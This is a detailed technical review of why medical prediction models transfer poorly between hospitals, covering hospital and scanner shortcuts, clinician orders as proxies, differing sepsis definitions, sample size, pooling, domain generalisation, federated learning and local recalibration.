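The network's high combined AUROC came from comparisons between the hospitals. Given how common pneumonia was at each hospital, in about 73% of the pairs that AUROC compares, the patient with pneumonia was from Mount Sinai and the patient without it was from NIH. A network can rank all of those pairs correctly by scoring every Mount Sinai image higher than every NIH image. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that did only this, and its AUROC was 0.861.

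To use this shortcut, a network has to recognise the hospital from the image. A network trained to do this correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the tokens would not have solved the problem, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

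The same can happen inside one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each portable X-ray in the test set came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates (41.1% and 32.8%, respectively).

A network may recognise the hospital without using this information to predict pneumonia. To test whether it did use it, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. They kept the overall prevalence of pneumonia at 5% in every set but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

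| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Internal AUROC | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the higher the internal score. This is strong evidence that the networks used the shortcut. The evidence that the shortcut made them worse at Indiana is weaker, because the 95% confidence interval for the lowest score there (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps with the one for the balanced network (0.645 to 0.819). In the original data, the network trained on both hospitals also had the highest score of the three at Indiana. The clearest harm is that the internal test made that network look much more accurate than it would be anywhere else.

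The hospitals differed in their patients and labelling as well as their equipment. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable X-rays of inpatients, whereas all of Indiana's were of outpatients. The labelling software for Mount Sinai also counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two hospitals used. Zech and colleagues could not determine how much each difference contributed.

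### Newer evidence from imaging

The pneumonia study is eight years old, but more recent networks can still identify where an image came from. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a network identified with near-perfect accuracy which of four public collections a chest X-ray belonged to. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten large models pretrained on tissue images. Most grouped images more clearly by medical centre than by biological class, partly because laboratories stain tissue differently.

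In pathology, too, a model's output for the same tissue can depend on the machine that scanned it. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) reports that foundation models still have this scanner bias.

In *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) looked for the same problem in MRI scans of 460 patients with liver scarring. The scans came from three machines, and the share of patients with cirrhosis, the most severe stage, was 38%, 61% and 52% respectively. Knowing the machine therefore helped predict the disease, as knowing the hospital did in the pneumonia study. The team could also identify the machine from every set of image features they tested, with AUROCs from 0.857 to 0.998.

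A random forest detected cirrhosis on the third scanner with an AUROC of 0.726 when its training data included other patients from that scanner, but 0.171, far worse than chance, without them. When the team investigated what looked like an extreme case of a shortcut, they found that a software error had left the liver region blank in 115 of the 460 examinations. Training on patients from every scanner had hidden the error, presumably because the forest could learn what a blank region meant on each one.

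The study also found that features revealing more about the scanner did not transfer any worse. Standard corrections for scanner differences neither removed this information nor clearly improved results on an unfamiliar scanner. Evidence that a network can recognise the hospital is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut, but measuring how much the shortcut matters requires testing on data from elsewhere.

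Testing a model at other hospitals does not expose every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show a drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) describes relying on the drain as a typical shortcut in chest X-ray models. Because hospitals everywhere use chest drains for this condition, a network that detects drains could score well at any of them. Zech and colleagues point out that such a network might miss patients who have just arrived in the emergency department and have no drain yet, and these are the patients who most need a diagnosis.

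### Tests that show what doctors suspect

Patient records contain a similar shortcut, since they show what the staff have already done. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. Doctors at hospital A order a blood culture only when they suspect an infection, while those at hospital B order one for most patients on arrival.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
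| Cultures ordered for patients with sepsis | 40 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Cultures ordered for other patients | 60 of 950 | 552 of 950 |
| Risk of sepsis if there is an order | 40% | 8% |
| Risk of sepsis if there is no order | 1.1% | 0.5% |

The input "culture ordered" is present and correctly coded at both hospitals, but patients with a culture ordered have a 40% risk of sepsis at hospital A and an 8% risk at hospital B. A model trained at hospital A on this input alone would predict 244 cases of sepsis at hospital B instead of 50, and its AUROC would fall from 0.87 to 0.69.

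Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, argue that developers often overlook this dependence. Training rewards a model only for accurate predictions, whether they come from the patient's condition or from the staff's response to it. The usual checks for data leakage do not help, because they detect information that would not have been available at the time of the prediction. A culture order passes these checks because it is already in the record. But someone must have suspected an infection to order the culture, so a model meant to warn doctors before they suspect anything cannot rely on the order being there.

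Yang and colleagues cite a result from *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) as evidence of how much staff activity reveals. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues used billing data for 42,896,026 stays at 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. They trained neural networks on patients' demographics, information available at admission and the items charged on the first day. The charges showed, for example, that a patient had received a troponin test (a blood test for heart damage), but not the result. The data also lacked vital signs and doctors' notes.

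| Outcome | AUROC with billing data | AUROC of published models with full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of at least 7 days | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The billing networks came within 0.04 to 0.06 of the published full-record models without using any test results. The comparison is imperfect because the full-record models used 216,221 different patients at two hospitals and had a full 24 hours of data. The billing networks often had less, since their data stopped at the end of the calendar day of admission. Demographics and admission details supplied most of the predictive information, so the result does not mean that doctors' decisions account for nearly all of a full-record model's performance.

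Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues found that the meaning of an order depends on its context, although they did not test transfer between hospitals either. A network trained only on heart-attack patients predicted their outcomes better than the general network, which had far more training data. The paper also describes how an order can mislead a model. If a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and the result is normal, the doctor may stop worrying, while a model that relies on the order still predicts a high risk.

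The size of this problem varies across evaluations of Epic's sepsis models. In a test cited by Yang and colleagues, an early version had an AUROC of 0.62 when the evaluators used all predictions made before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The AUROC fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when they excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, which covers two county emergency departments, found that version 1 alerted doctors a median of 0 minutes before sepsis onset.

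Version 2 seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. At the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied, limiting the evaluation to the time before the first relevant order lowered the AUROC only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, evaluated version 2 at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham. With the definition of sepsis used in training, AUROC did not fall when they counted only predictions made before an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate order.

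That drop does not directly measure how much the model relied on lactate orders because, as Yang and colleagues explain, removing later predictions also changes which patients remain and how common sepsis is among them. Even so, a hospital should test a model at the stage of care where it intends to use it. Hospitals where staff are slow to suspect sepsis may benefit most from an early warning, but the orders the model relies on would come late or not at all there.

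### Different treatment for the same patient

Treatment can change an input's meaning even when every hospital performs the same tests. Lasko and colleagues discuss a 1997 model that predicted death from pneumonia in hospital patients. Patients who also had asthma were more likely to survive than others, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. At a hospital without that practice, asthma could be associated with a higher risk of death.

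Lasko and colleagues think the researchers in this case asked the wrong question. The researchers wanted to know which patients would survive if doctors sent them home, but the data only recorded who survived with the usual hospital care. The model's answer was correct for the care those patients received.

*Dose Prediction with Deep Learning for Prostate Cancer Radiation Therapy* (Kandalan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained on the treatment plans of 108 patients at one institution. The network's inputs are the outlines of the target area and nearby organs, and its output is the radiation dose each point in the body should receive. The outlines don't show local preferences, such as how much extra dose to the hips is acceptable to spare the bladder.

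At a second institution, which used different planning software, the network's predictions differed from the real plans by 6.9% for the average dose to the target and 7.75% for the average dose to the bladder. After the team retrained part of the network on 20 of that institution's plans, these errors fell to 1.6% and 1.8%. The main cause was probably the difference in planning style, since the inputs were of the same kind and 20 examples corrected most of the error.

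The network also did poorly on one planning style within its own institution, in which planners accepted a higher dose to the hips to protect the bladder and rectum. Only three test patients had plans in that style, so the size of the drop in performance is uncertain. The result still shows that doctors at the same institution can differ enough to affect a model.

These errors are differences from local practice and not necessarily medical mistakes. All the real plans followed clinical guidelines, and the network's predictions also met the planning goals, but in the style of its training plans. The second institution would have had to decide whether to adapt the network to its own habits or reconsider those habits.

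### One sepsis model, three definitions of sepsis

When a model moves to a new hospital, a change in how staff define the outcome is hard to separate from a change in patients. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis. Their data covered 198,494 hospital visits between March and August 2024. Mass General Brigham had trained its copy of version 2 of Epic's sepsis model on earlier local patients, using the Sepsis-3 definition. Staff did not see the scores during the study.

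| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The last column is roughly the average PPV across all possible cut-offs. For random predictions, it equals the share of visits with sepsis.

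The AUROC varied by 0.09 even though the patients, hospitals and predictions were identical. That is more than twice the 0.037 that intensive-care models lose on average at new hospitals. A published drop of a few hundredths could therefore come entirely from a different definition. Lasko and colleagues suggest that a more careful definition of sepsis at least partly explains the poor results of Epic's first sepsis model in outside tests.

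The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, even though it was trained on Sepsis-3 labels. This may be because SEP-1 requires signs of inflammation such as fever or a fast pulse, and the model's inputs include vital signs. But a larger share of its alerts was correct under Sepsis-3, because more than twice as many visits meet that definition.

The definitions also differ on when sepsis begins. The median time from arrival to onset was 1.7 hours for an Adult Sepsis Event, 4.1 hours for Sepsis-3 and 5.8 hours for SEP-1. An alert three hours after arrival could therefore come before onset under one definition and after it under another.

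### Why careful models can fail too

Lasko and colleagues list overfitting, leaked information, mismatched definitions and asking the wrong question as problems that developers can prevent with enough care. Their main argument is that developers should still expect a model free of these mistakes to perform worse at a new hospital.

A heart attack has causes, such as a blocked artery, and effects, such as the release of enzymes from dying muscle. The link between these and the disease should be much the same everywhere. But a model receives only observations of them, which depend on which tests a hospital performs, when it performs them and how.

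Let o be the observations, t the hospital, and c and e the underlying causes and effects. The argument then amounts to

p(y | o, t) = Σ p(y | c, e) p(c, e | o, t)

where the sum runs over all possible causes and effects. The first factor is medical knowledge that holds at every hospital. The second is the probability of a particular underlying condition given what the record shows, and it depends on the hospital. In the blood-culture example, an order at hospital A is good evidence of an infection, while at hospital B it is weak evidence. A model trained only on observations learns the two factors as one, and more training data from the same hospital will not separate them.

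Lasko and colleagues also object to describing a model's use of shortcuts as cheating. The model's task is to predict the outcome from the available data, and it cannot distinguish patterns caused by disease from those caused by hospital routine. Doctors use information about hospital routine too. For example, a radiologist wants to know who ordered a scan and why.

For the same reason, they doubt that removing every unstable input would work. If nearly everything in a record depends on local practice, the model would have few inputs left.

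The argument gives a reason to expect some loss of performance, but it gives no estimate of how much. Lasko and colleagues know of no experiment that measures how much of the loss is avoidable. Sepsis Watch kept a high AUROC when it moved from North Carolina to Ohio, so local practice can have little effect on how well a model ranks patients.

They propose solving this by training two models. Each hospital trains its own process model, which estimates the patient's underlying condition from the local record. All hospitals share a disease model, which makes the prediction from that estimate.

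One system for retinal disease first mapped the layers of tissue in the retina, then used the map to decide which patients needed a specialist. Its error rate rose from 5.5% to 46% on images from a different type of scanner. When its developers retrained only the mapping step for the new scanner, the error rate fell to about 3%.

The retina is a favourable case because the developers knew which hidden structures mattered and experts could label them. For a whole patient record, nobody has a complete list of the underlying causes and effects. If the process model estimates these causes and effects poorly, differences between hospitals will again affect the prediction. Each hospital would still need enough local data to train its own process model.

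## Small datasets and the effect of pooling hospitals

Few hospitals have enough labelled cases to train a reliable model on their own. In the 535 papers that *Radiology artificial intelligence* reviews, the median study had 460 patients. Of these studies, 44% used data from a single hospital, 12% used data from more than one hospital, and most of the rest used public datasets.

### Why there are so few cases

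Many outcomes that doctors want to predict are rare. Sabovčik, Ntalianis and colleagues (2022), in *Improving predictive performance in incident heart failure using machine learning*, combined six large cohorts totalling 43,817 people. They had to exclude 13,463, including 5,058 with no recorded outcome. Of the remaining 30,354, only 1,068 developed heart failure during a median follow-up of 5.4 years.

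Labels are hard to obtain even when a condition is common. Mojab, Nallabothula and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Multi-Domain Data Applications for Generalizations to Clinical Settings*, say that labelling medical images takes at least two experts. Their eye hospital in Chicago had about four million unlabelled images, and they took the diagnoses from billing codes, which is much quicker than having an expert read the images but less reliable. Privacy rules and unclear ownership restrict access even to unlabelled images.

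A small dataset causes three problems. A few unusual patients can make the fitted weights unstable. Patients from one hospital may be too alike to reveal which signals are shortcuts. A small test set can also miss a serious failure. Collecting data from more patients at the same hospital makes the weights more stable, but it does not expose a shortcut that works for all of that hospital's patients.

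### Unstable weights

An overfitted model scores higher on its training patients than on other patients from the same source. *Dosimetry-guided morphomic modeling using daily FBCT for automated all-in-one radiotherapy eligibility assessment*, a 2026 study of cervical cancer, is an extreme case, with at most 18 training patients. Its two decision-tree models had AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.984 on those patients but 0.914 and 0.904 on others. The test scores were still rising when the training set reached 18 patients, and they varied considerably depending on which patients the team happened to draw.

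Overfitting can look like a failure to transfer. Chen, Bian and Li (2026), in *Early recognition of sepsis-associated acute kidney injury*, trained a neural network on 800 patients from Boston's MIMIC-IV database. Its AUROC was 0.907 on those patients, 0.827 on 200 others from Boston and 0.749 on 400 at a hospital in Shandong, China. About half of the total decline therefore occurred between the two Boston groups. The true share is probably higher, because the team kept the version of the network that scored best on the 200 test patients, which inflates the 0.827.

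For a regression model, a standard formula gives the number of patients n needed to keep overfitting small:

n = P / ((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S))

P is the number of weights to fit. S is usually set to 0.9, meaning predictions should be no more than about 10% too extreme. R² measures how much of the variation in outcomes the model explains. For a model with 20 weights that achieves 15% of the highest possible R², the formula gives a minimum of about 1,800 patients if 20% of patients have the outcome, and about 6,600 if 2% do. A neural network has far more weights, and training constrains them in ways the formula does not account for, so the result is only a rough minimum.

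Even a large dataset may contain few patients like the one a doctor is treating. *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions* (Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues, 2025) expresses the uncertainty of a single prediction as an effective number of similar patients. A predicted risk of 20% based on an effective 25 patients is as uncertain as a count of 5 cases in 25, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 39%.

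### Models that score alike at home and differ elsewhere

Suppose a network combines two signals, a and b:

score = w₁a + w₂b

Suppose a model scores each patient with a weighted sum of a, a sign of disease, and b, an effect of the local camera. If a and b are equal in every patient at the training hospital, all pairs of weights that add up to 1 give the same scores, so no test there can distinguish between them. At a hospital with a different camera, a patient might have a = 1 and b = 0. The weights (1, 0) give this patient a score of 1, (0.5, 0.5) give 0.5, and (0, 1) give 0.

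D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Which model it produces can depend on something as arbitrary as the random starting weights.

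They tested this on a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, using images from the United States and India. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. The copies' AUROCs varied more on 287 images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set of 3,712 images. Smaller test sets produce more variation, but a statistical test suggested that this did not fully explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies were almost equally well calibrated on each of the four familiar camera types, but their calibration clearly differed on the unfamiliar one.

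A similar experiment with ten copies of a skin-condition classifier was less conclusive. The copies' accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. Chance could easily explain this in three of the four skin types tested, and the evidence was weak in the fourth, which had 798 cases (p = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory.

Underspecification differs from the hospital shortcut in the pneumonia study. In that study, training favoured the shortcut because a network that ignored the hospital would have scored lower on the combined data. In an underspecified problem, a network without the shortcut would score just as well on data from the training site, but training does not favour it. This is more hopeful, since developers could in principle get a model that transfers better without losing accuracy at the training site, though they would need data from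 other sites to recognise it.

Most external validations leave out uncertainty from variation between training runs. A study that tests one trained copy of a model at a new hospital reports a confidence interval for that copy only. Retraining with the same data and code could give a copy that does noticeably better or worse there.

### How many cases a test needs

If a model detects 16 of 20 cases at a new hospital, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The model could therefore be missing anywhere from about 8% to 42% of cases. With 160 of 200 cases detected, the interval narrows to 74% to 85%. Its width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so ten times as many cases make it only about three times narrower.

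The number of cases matters more than the number of patients. In the Boston sepsis data that Tuttle and colleagues used, 3.3% of hospital stays involved sepsis. At that rate, the two tests would require the following:

| Cases | Hospital stays needed | 95% interval for a sensitivity of 80% | 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 600 | 58% to 92% | 0.68 to 0.92 |
| 200 | About 6,000 | 74% to 85% | 0.76 to 0.84 |

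The AUROC intervals come from a common approximation and show how hard it is to detect the average drop of 0.037 in intensive-care models. A test with 20 cases would almost certainly miss it, and with 200 cases the margin of error is still as large as the drop. Many small studies that report "no significant drop" could therefore have missed a drop of this size.

In the third article of their series on evaluating prediction models, Riley and colleagues say that many external validation studies are too small to give reliable answers. They advise against rules of thumb, such as a fixed number of cases, and recommend a calculation for the particular model and setting. For example, to measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs

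n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246 cases

or about 7,500 stays at the Boston rate of sepsis. Calibration and AUROC need their own calculations, and the largest answer decides the size of the study.

*Importance of sample size on the quality and utility of AI-based prediction* (2025) applies the same advice to AI, covering training and testing. It notes that most AI studies give no reason for their sample size, although software to calculate it already exists.

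### More patients or more hospitals?

Adding hospitals to a training set usually adds patients too, so an improvement could come from either. *Fighting the scanner effect in brain MRI segmentation* (2022) varied the two separately for a network that outlines brain structures. In one experiment, the team kept all 70 training datasets and increased the total number of scans from 70 to 1,049. In the other, they took 15 scans per dataset and increased the number of datasets from 1 to 70. At each step, they tested the network on 110 new scans from the training datasets and 110 scans from four datasets not used in training.

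Adding scans to each dataset improved accuracy on both test sets, while adding more datasets gradually closed the gap in accuracy between them. This suggests that variety itself matters for transfer, but the experiments don't fully separate variety from quantity, because adding datasets also increased the total number of scans. The internal test scans came from whichever datasets were in the training set at the time, so that test also became more varied, and part of the gap may have closed because it got harder.

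*Deep Learning-Based Diffusion MRI Tractography* (2025) compared two networks for mapping nerve fibres, one trained on 20 people from six sites and the other on 20 people from one site. On 28 test subjects, the six-site network had a Dice score of 0.645 and the single-site network 0.627. The single-site network did no worse at the other five sites (0.631) than at its own (0.620), so the sites probably differed too little for training on several of them to matter.

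Other studies changed the amount and variety of training data at the same time. In *Generalizable machine learning models for rapid antimicrobial resistance prediction*, training on three hospitals instead of one raised the area under the precision-recall curve by an average of 11% at hospitals outside the training data. At a hospital already in the training data, however, a model trained on a single hospital could do better than one trained on three. In the heart-failure study, a model trained on five cohorts had a c-index (a version of AUROC for events over time) of 0.812 on a sixth cohort, from Flanders, compared with an average of 0.714 for models trained on one cohort. Pooling five cohorts added both people and variety, so Sabovčik and colleagues cannot say which helped.

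Comparisons can also mislead when test patients were used for training. When Chen and colleagues added the Shandong patients to their training data, the AUROC for the Shandong hospital rose from 0.749 to 0.875, but most of the patients in that test were now in the training data. On held-out patients from both hospitals, the network trained on the pooled data had an AUROC of only 0.722.

*ARMD-Predict* (2026), a four-site study of antibiotic resistance, reports a milder version of this problem. At one hospital system, the single-site models were tested on a median of 18,869 cultures, because none had been in their training data, while the pooled models were tested on 3,729. The team therefore warns that the two results are not matched by patient. It also compared pooled models with and without the hospital's identity as an input, and left it out of the released versions. A model could still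 infer the hospital from other inputs, as the networks in the pneumonia study did.

### Four intensive-care datasets

Rockenschaub and colleagues tested both transfer and pooling on 334,812 intensive-care stays, of which 311,400 met their criteria. The stays came from AUMCdb (one hospital in Amsterdam), HiRID (one in Switzerland), MIMIC-IV (one in Boston) and eICU (208 US hospitals). They converted the data to the same 52 variables, which included vital signs and laboratory results but no drugs or procedures. They then trained neural networks to predict death in intensive care from the first 24 hours of data, and to predict kidney injury and sepsis six hours ahead.

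The table gives AUROCs for a recurrent network. The second column shows the range across models each trained on one of the other three datasets.

| Outcome and test data | One outside dataset, worst to best | Three outside datasets pooled | Local data only | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, Amsterdam | 0.753 to 0.825 | 0.827 | 0.839 | 0.842 |
| Death, Switzerland | 0.746 to 0.808 | 0.785 | 0.859 | 0.864 |
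| Death, eICU | 0.730 to 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Death, Boston | 0.756 to 0.848 | 0.839 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Kidney injury, Amsterdam | 0.704 to 0.884 | 0.856 | 0.885 | 0.899 |
| Kidney injury, Switzerland | 0.645 to 0.709 | 0.683 | 0.826 | 0.815 |
| Kidney injury, eICU | 0.640 to 0.842 | 0.804 | 0.875 | 0.863 |
| Kidney injury, Boston | 0.641 to 0.848 | 0.835 | 0.876 | 0.873 |
| Sepsis, Amsterdam | 0.697 to 0.723 | 0.742 | 0.753 | 0.808 |
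| Sepsis, Switzerland | 0.672 to 0.722 | 0.746 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| Sepsis, eICU | 0.597 to 0.697 | 0.711 | 0.741 | 0.744 |
| Sepsis, Boston | 0.657 to 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.816 | 0.831 |

The largest loss was 0.21, when the Amsterdam kidney-injury model fell from 0.885 on Amsterdam data to 0.675 on eICU. Models trained on the two US datasets generally transferred better, especially between those two datasets.

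A model trained on three pooled datasets performed about as well as one trained on the best single dataset, scoring 0.004 lower on average over the 12 rows. It scored higher in all four sepsis tests and lower in all four kidney injury tests. But a new hospital does not know in advance which outside source will suit it best. The pooled model scored 0.05 higher than the average single-source model, so its main benefit is protection against choosing a bad source. It still scored about 0.045 lower than a model trained on local data.

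Rockenschaub and colleagues argue that training on more hospitals makes it more likely that at least one resembles the next hospital. However, the model trained on eICU, which has 208 hospitals and more than twice as many stays as the Boston dataset, did slightly worse than the Boston model in five of the six tests on European data. Many hospitals from one country may not provide the variety a model needs to work well in another. An earlier study, *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (2018), found that models trained on some eICU hospitals lost little performance at others, and that pooling the hospitals' data was better than training at each hospital alone.

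The pooled models often overestimated risk, even though the team had corrected the probabilities using held-out patients from the training datasets. One likely reason is that death rates differed. In the three datasets other than eICU, 8.7% of the patients in the mortality analysis died, compared with 5.5% in eICU. This cannot explain every case, since by the same reasoning a pooled model would underestimate deaths in Amsterdam, where 15.8% died.

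Differences in labelling may account for some of the drop in AUROC. The Swiss data and eICU had no reliable bacterial culture results, so the team defined suspected infection in those datasets from antibiotics alone. For the Amsterdam and Boston data, they also required a culture.

### Comparing with a locally trained model

A model's score at its home site can be a misleading baseline, as with the septic-shock networks from Boston and Amsterdam. Rockenschaub and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model that scored 0.749 in eICU, where they trained it, and 0.769 in Boston. A model trained in Boston scored 0.824 there, so the eICU model fell 0.055 short even though it scored 0.020 higher than at home.

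A local comparator can also help explain a failure. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. The models had performed very well on separate data from many institutions but did much worse at one hospital. The team then trained new models there with the same method and data elements, and these performed very well, so neither the method nor the choice of variables could be the cause. The team suspects that the problem lies in the outcome being predicted, since a child's move to intensive care depends on free beds, staffing and local rules. Pooling data from more hospitals would not let a model account for these factors unless they were among its inputs.

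How useful a local model is as a comparator depends on the local data. In Amsterdam, a sepsis model trained on all four datasets scored 0.808, compared with 0.742 for the pooled model and 0.753 for the local one. A hospital that compared only the last two might conclude that little was left to gain. Amsterdam had only 764 sepsis cases, too few to train a local model that reached the accuracy possible with more data. A local model can also set the benchmark too high. If it exploits local ordering habits, its score includes accuracy that a hospital might not want from an early-warning system.

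### Training methods designed to generalise

Ordinary pooled training minimises the average error over all the training data. Domain-generalisation algorithms add a further aim, to favour patterns that hold at every training hospital. One of them, VREx, minimises

loss = average of L_e + λ × variance of L_e

where L_e is the error at hospital e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A shortcut that works at only one hospital makes the errors unequal, so the penalty discourages it. Rockenschaub and colleagues compared five such algorithms with ordinary training, each time leaving out the test dataset. Over the 12 combinations of outcome and dataset, their published AUROCs give these differences:

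| Algorithm | What it encourages | Average change | Worst and best change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | Low error at the worst training hospital | +0.001 | −0.014 to +0.015 |
| CORAL | Similar internal features at every hospital | −0.007 | −0.081 to +0.030 |
| MLDG | Updates that also help at hospitals held back during training | −0.010 | −0.061 to +0.010 |
| VREx | Similar error at every hospital | −0.038 | −0.148 to +0.071 |
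| Fishr | Similar learning signals at every hospital | −0.112 | −0.203 to +0.047 |

No algorithm consistently beat ordinary training. VREx produced the largest improvement, raising the Swiss kidney-injury score from 0.683 to 0.754, but it lowered the kidney-injury score on the other three datasets. GroupDRO was the only algorithm that was never significantly worse than ordinary training, and it was significantly better in two of the 12 tests. The threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), so about three of the 60 comparisons would show a significant improvement by chance. Three training datasets may also be too few for an algorithm to identify which patterns are stable.

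A newer study had more datasets and found small gains. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, used 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases. Their method minimises

Σ_e [ Σ_i (y_i − ŷ_i)² + (γ − 1) (Σ_i (y_i − ŷ_i))² / n_e ]

where y_i is the true value for patient i, ŷ_i the prediction, and n_e the number of observations in database e. With γ = 1, this is ordinary training. A larger γ penalises predictions that are too high on average in one database and too low in another.

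A decision-tree version of the method, which predicts creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) a day ahead, reduced the squared error by about 1% for four of the databases and 3% for a Chinese children's hospital. These reductions were obtained with a well-chosen γ. The usual way of choosing γ, by leaving out one training database at a time, gave values that were too small for the most unusual hospitals, where the method can help most. The study did not test neural networks.

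Simpler models may also limit the loss of performance. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, a 2026 comparison of data from a European university hospital with MIMIC-IV, found that regression and similar models transferred more reliably than boosted trees or neural networks, which often overfitted local patterns.

### How much outside data is worth

Londschien and colleagues also measured the value of outside data as the number of local patients needed to train an equally good model. For predicting creatinine at the Chinese children's hospital, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match a model trained on the six main databases. At hospitals more like those in the training data, it took far more.

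They therefore base their advice on how many local patients a hospital has. With very few, it should use the outside model unchanged. With more, it should adjust that model to its own data. With a large number, it should train its own model and ignore the outside data. They also cite a rule of thumb from earlier work on the same collection that quadrupling the outside data helps about as much as doubling the local data.

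The four-dataset experiment fits this pattern. Adding the other three datasets to the local one raised the sepsis AUROC by 0.055 in Amsterdam, which had 764 sepsis cases, but by only 0.016 in Switzerland (1,986 cases), 0.015 in Boston (3,730) and 0.003 in eICU (5,835). For kidney injury, which was much more common, the gain in Amsterdam was 0.014 and there was no gain in the other three.

### Federated learning

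Hospitals that cannot share records can still train a model together. In federated learning, a central server sends the same network to every hospital. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients and returns only the weights, W_k. The server then averages them:

W = Σ_k (n_k / n) W_k

where n_k is the number of training cases at hospital k and n is the total. It sends the average back, and the next round begins.

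*Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* used federated training to outline brain tumours. On data from outside the training group, the final network's Dice scores were 15% to 27% higher than those of the public model it started from, depending on the part of the tumour. This comparison shows the benefit of the extra data, but not whether federated training works as well as pooling the records.

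*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) compared federated averaging with pooled training on 122,251 intensive-care stays from three US health systems. The network learned to predict the next event in a patient's record, and a simple classifier then used its internal features to predict 12 outcomes. Federated averaging performed close to pooled training, and most of the gain came in the first 5 to 10 rounds.

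However, pooling itself added little to average performance. The average AUROC was 0.810 for networks trained and tested in the same health system and 0.816 for a network trained on all three systems. Outside data helped mainly where local data were scarce, and locally trained models became competitive at about 3,000 training examples.

Networks that moved to another health system without pooling scored 0.785, a loss of 0.025, while a conventional decision-tree model lost 0.079. This comparison may favour the networks, because the paper's description suggests that each health system trained the final classifier on its own labelled patients, as in the study that moved a network from Toronto to Boston.

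Federated learning also does not make the records compatible, so experts first mapped all three health systems' data to a common intensive-care format. Burkhart and colleagues conclude that combining the weights is now less of a difficulty than using records from very different hospitals to improve predictions at a particular one, a problem they leave open.

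## Adapting an existing model with local data

A hospital with too few cases to train a good model can start from another hospital's model and adjust it. It can change the score that triggers an alert, correct the model's probabilities, or continue training the network on its own patients. A hospital with plenty of data can keep only the design and train the weights from scratch. Methods that change more of the model generally need more local data.

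| Method | What changes | What the hospital needs | What it can repair | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the cut-off | The score that triggers an alert | The model's scores and some local cases | Too many or too few alerts | Ranking, displayed probabilities |
| Recalibration | One or two numbers applied to every prediction | The same, or sometimes only the local prevalence | Probabilities that are too high, too low or too extreme | Ranking |
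| Fine-tuning | Some or all of the network's weights | The network itself and labelled local patients | Inputs that carry a different risk or look different | Information missing from the inputs |
| Retraining from scratch | All the weights and, if necessary, the list of inputs | Many labelled local patients | The same, and a mismatch in the list of inputs | Information that the hospital does not record |

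### Moving the alert threshold

A hospital that wants to catch 85% of cases can run the model on past patients whose outcomes it knows and set the cut-off score so that 15% of those who had the disease fall below it. With 200 cases, 30 fall below the cut-off, but with 20 cases only three do, so one or two unusual patients can move it a long way.

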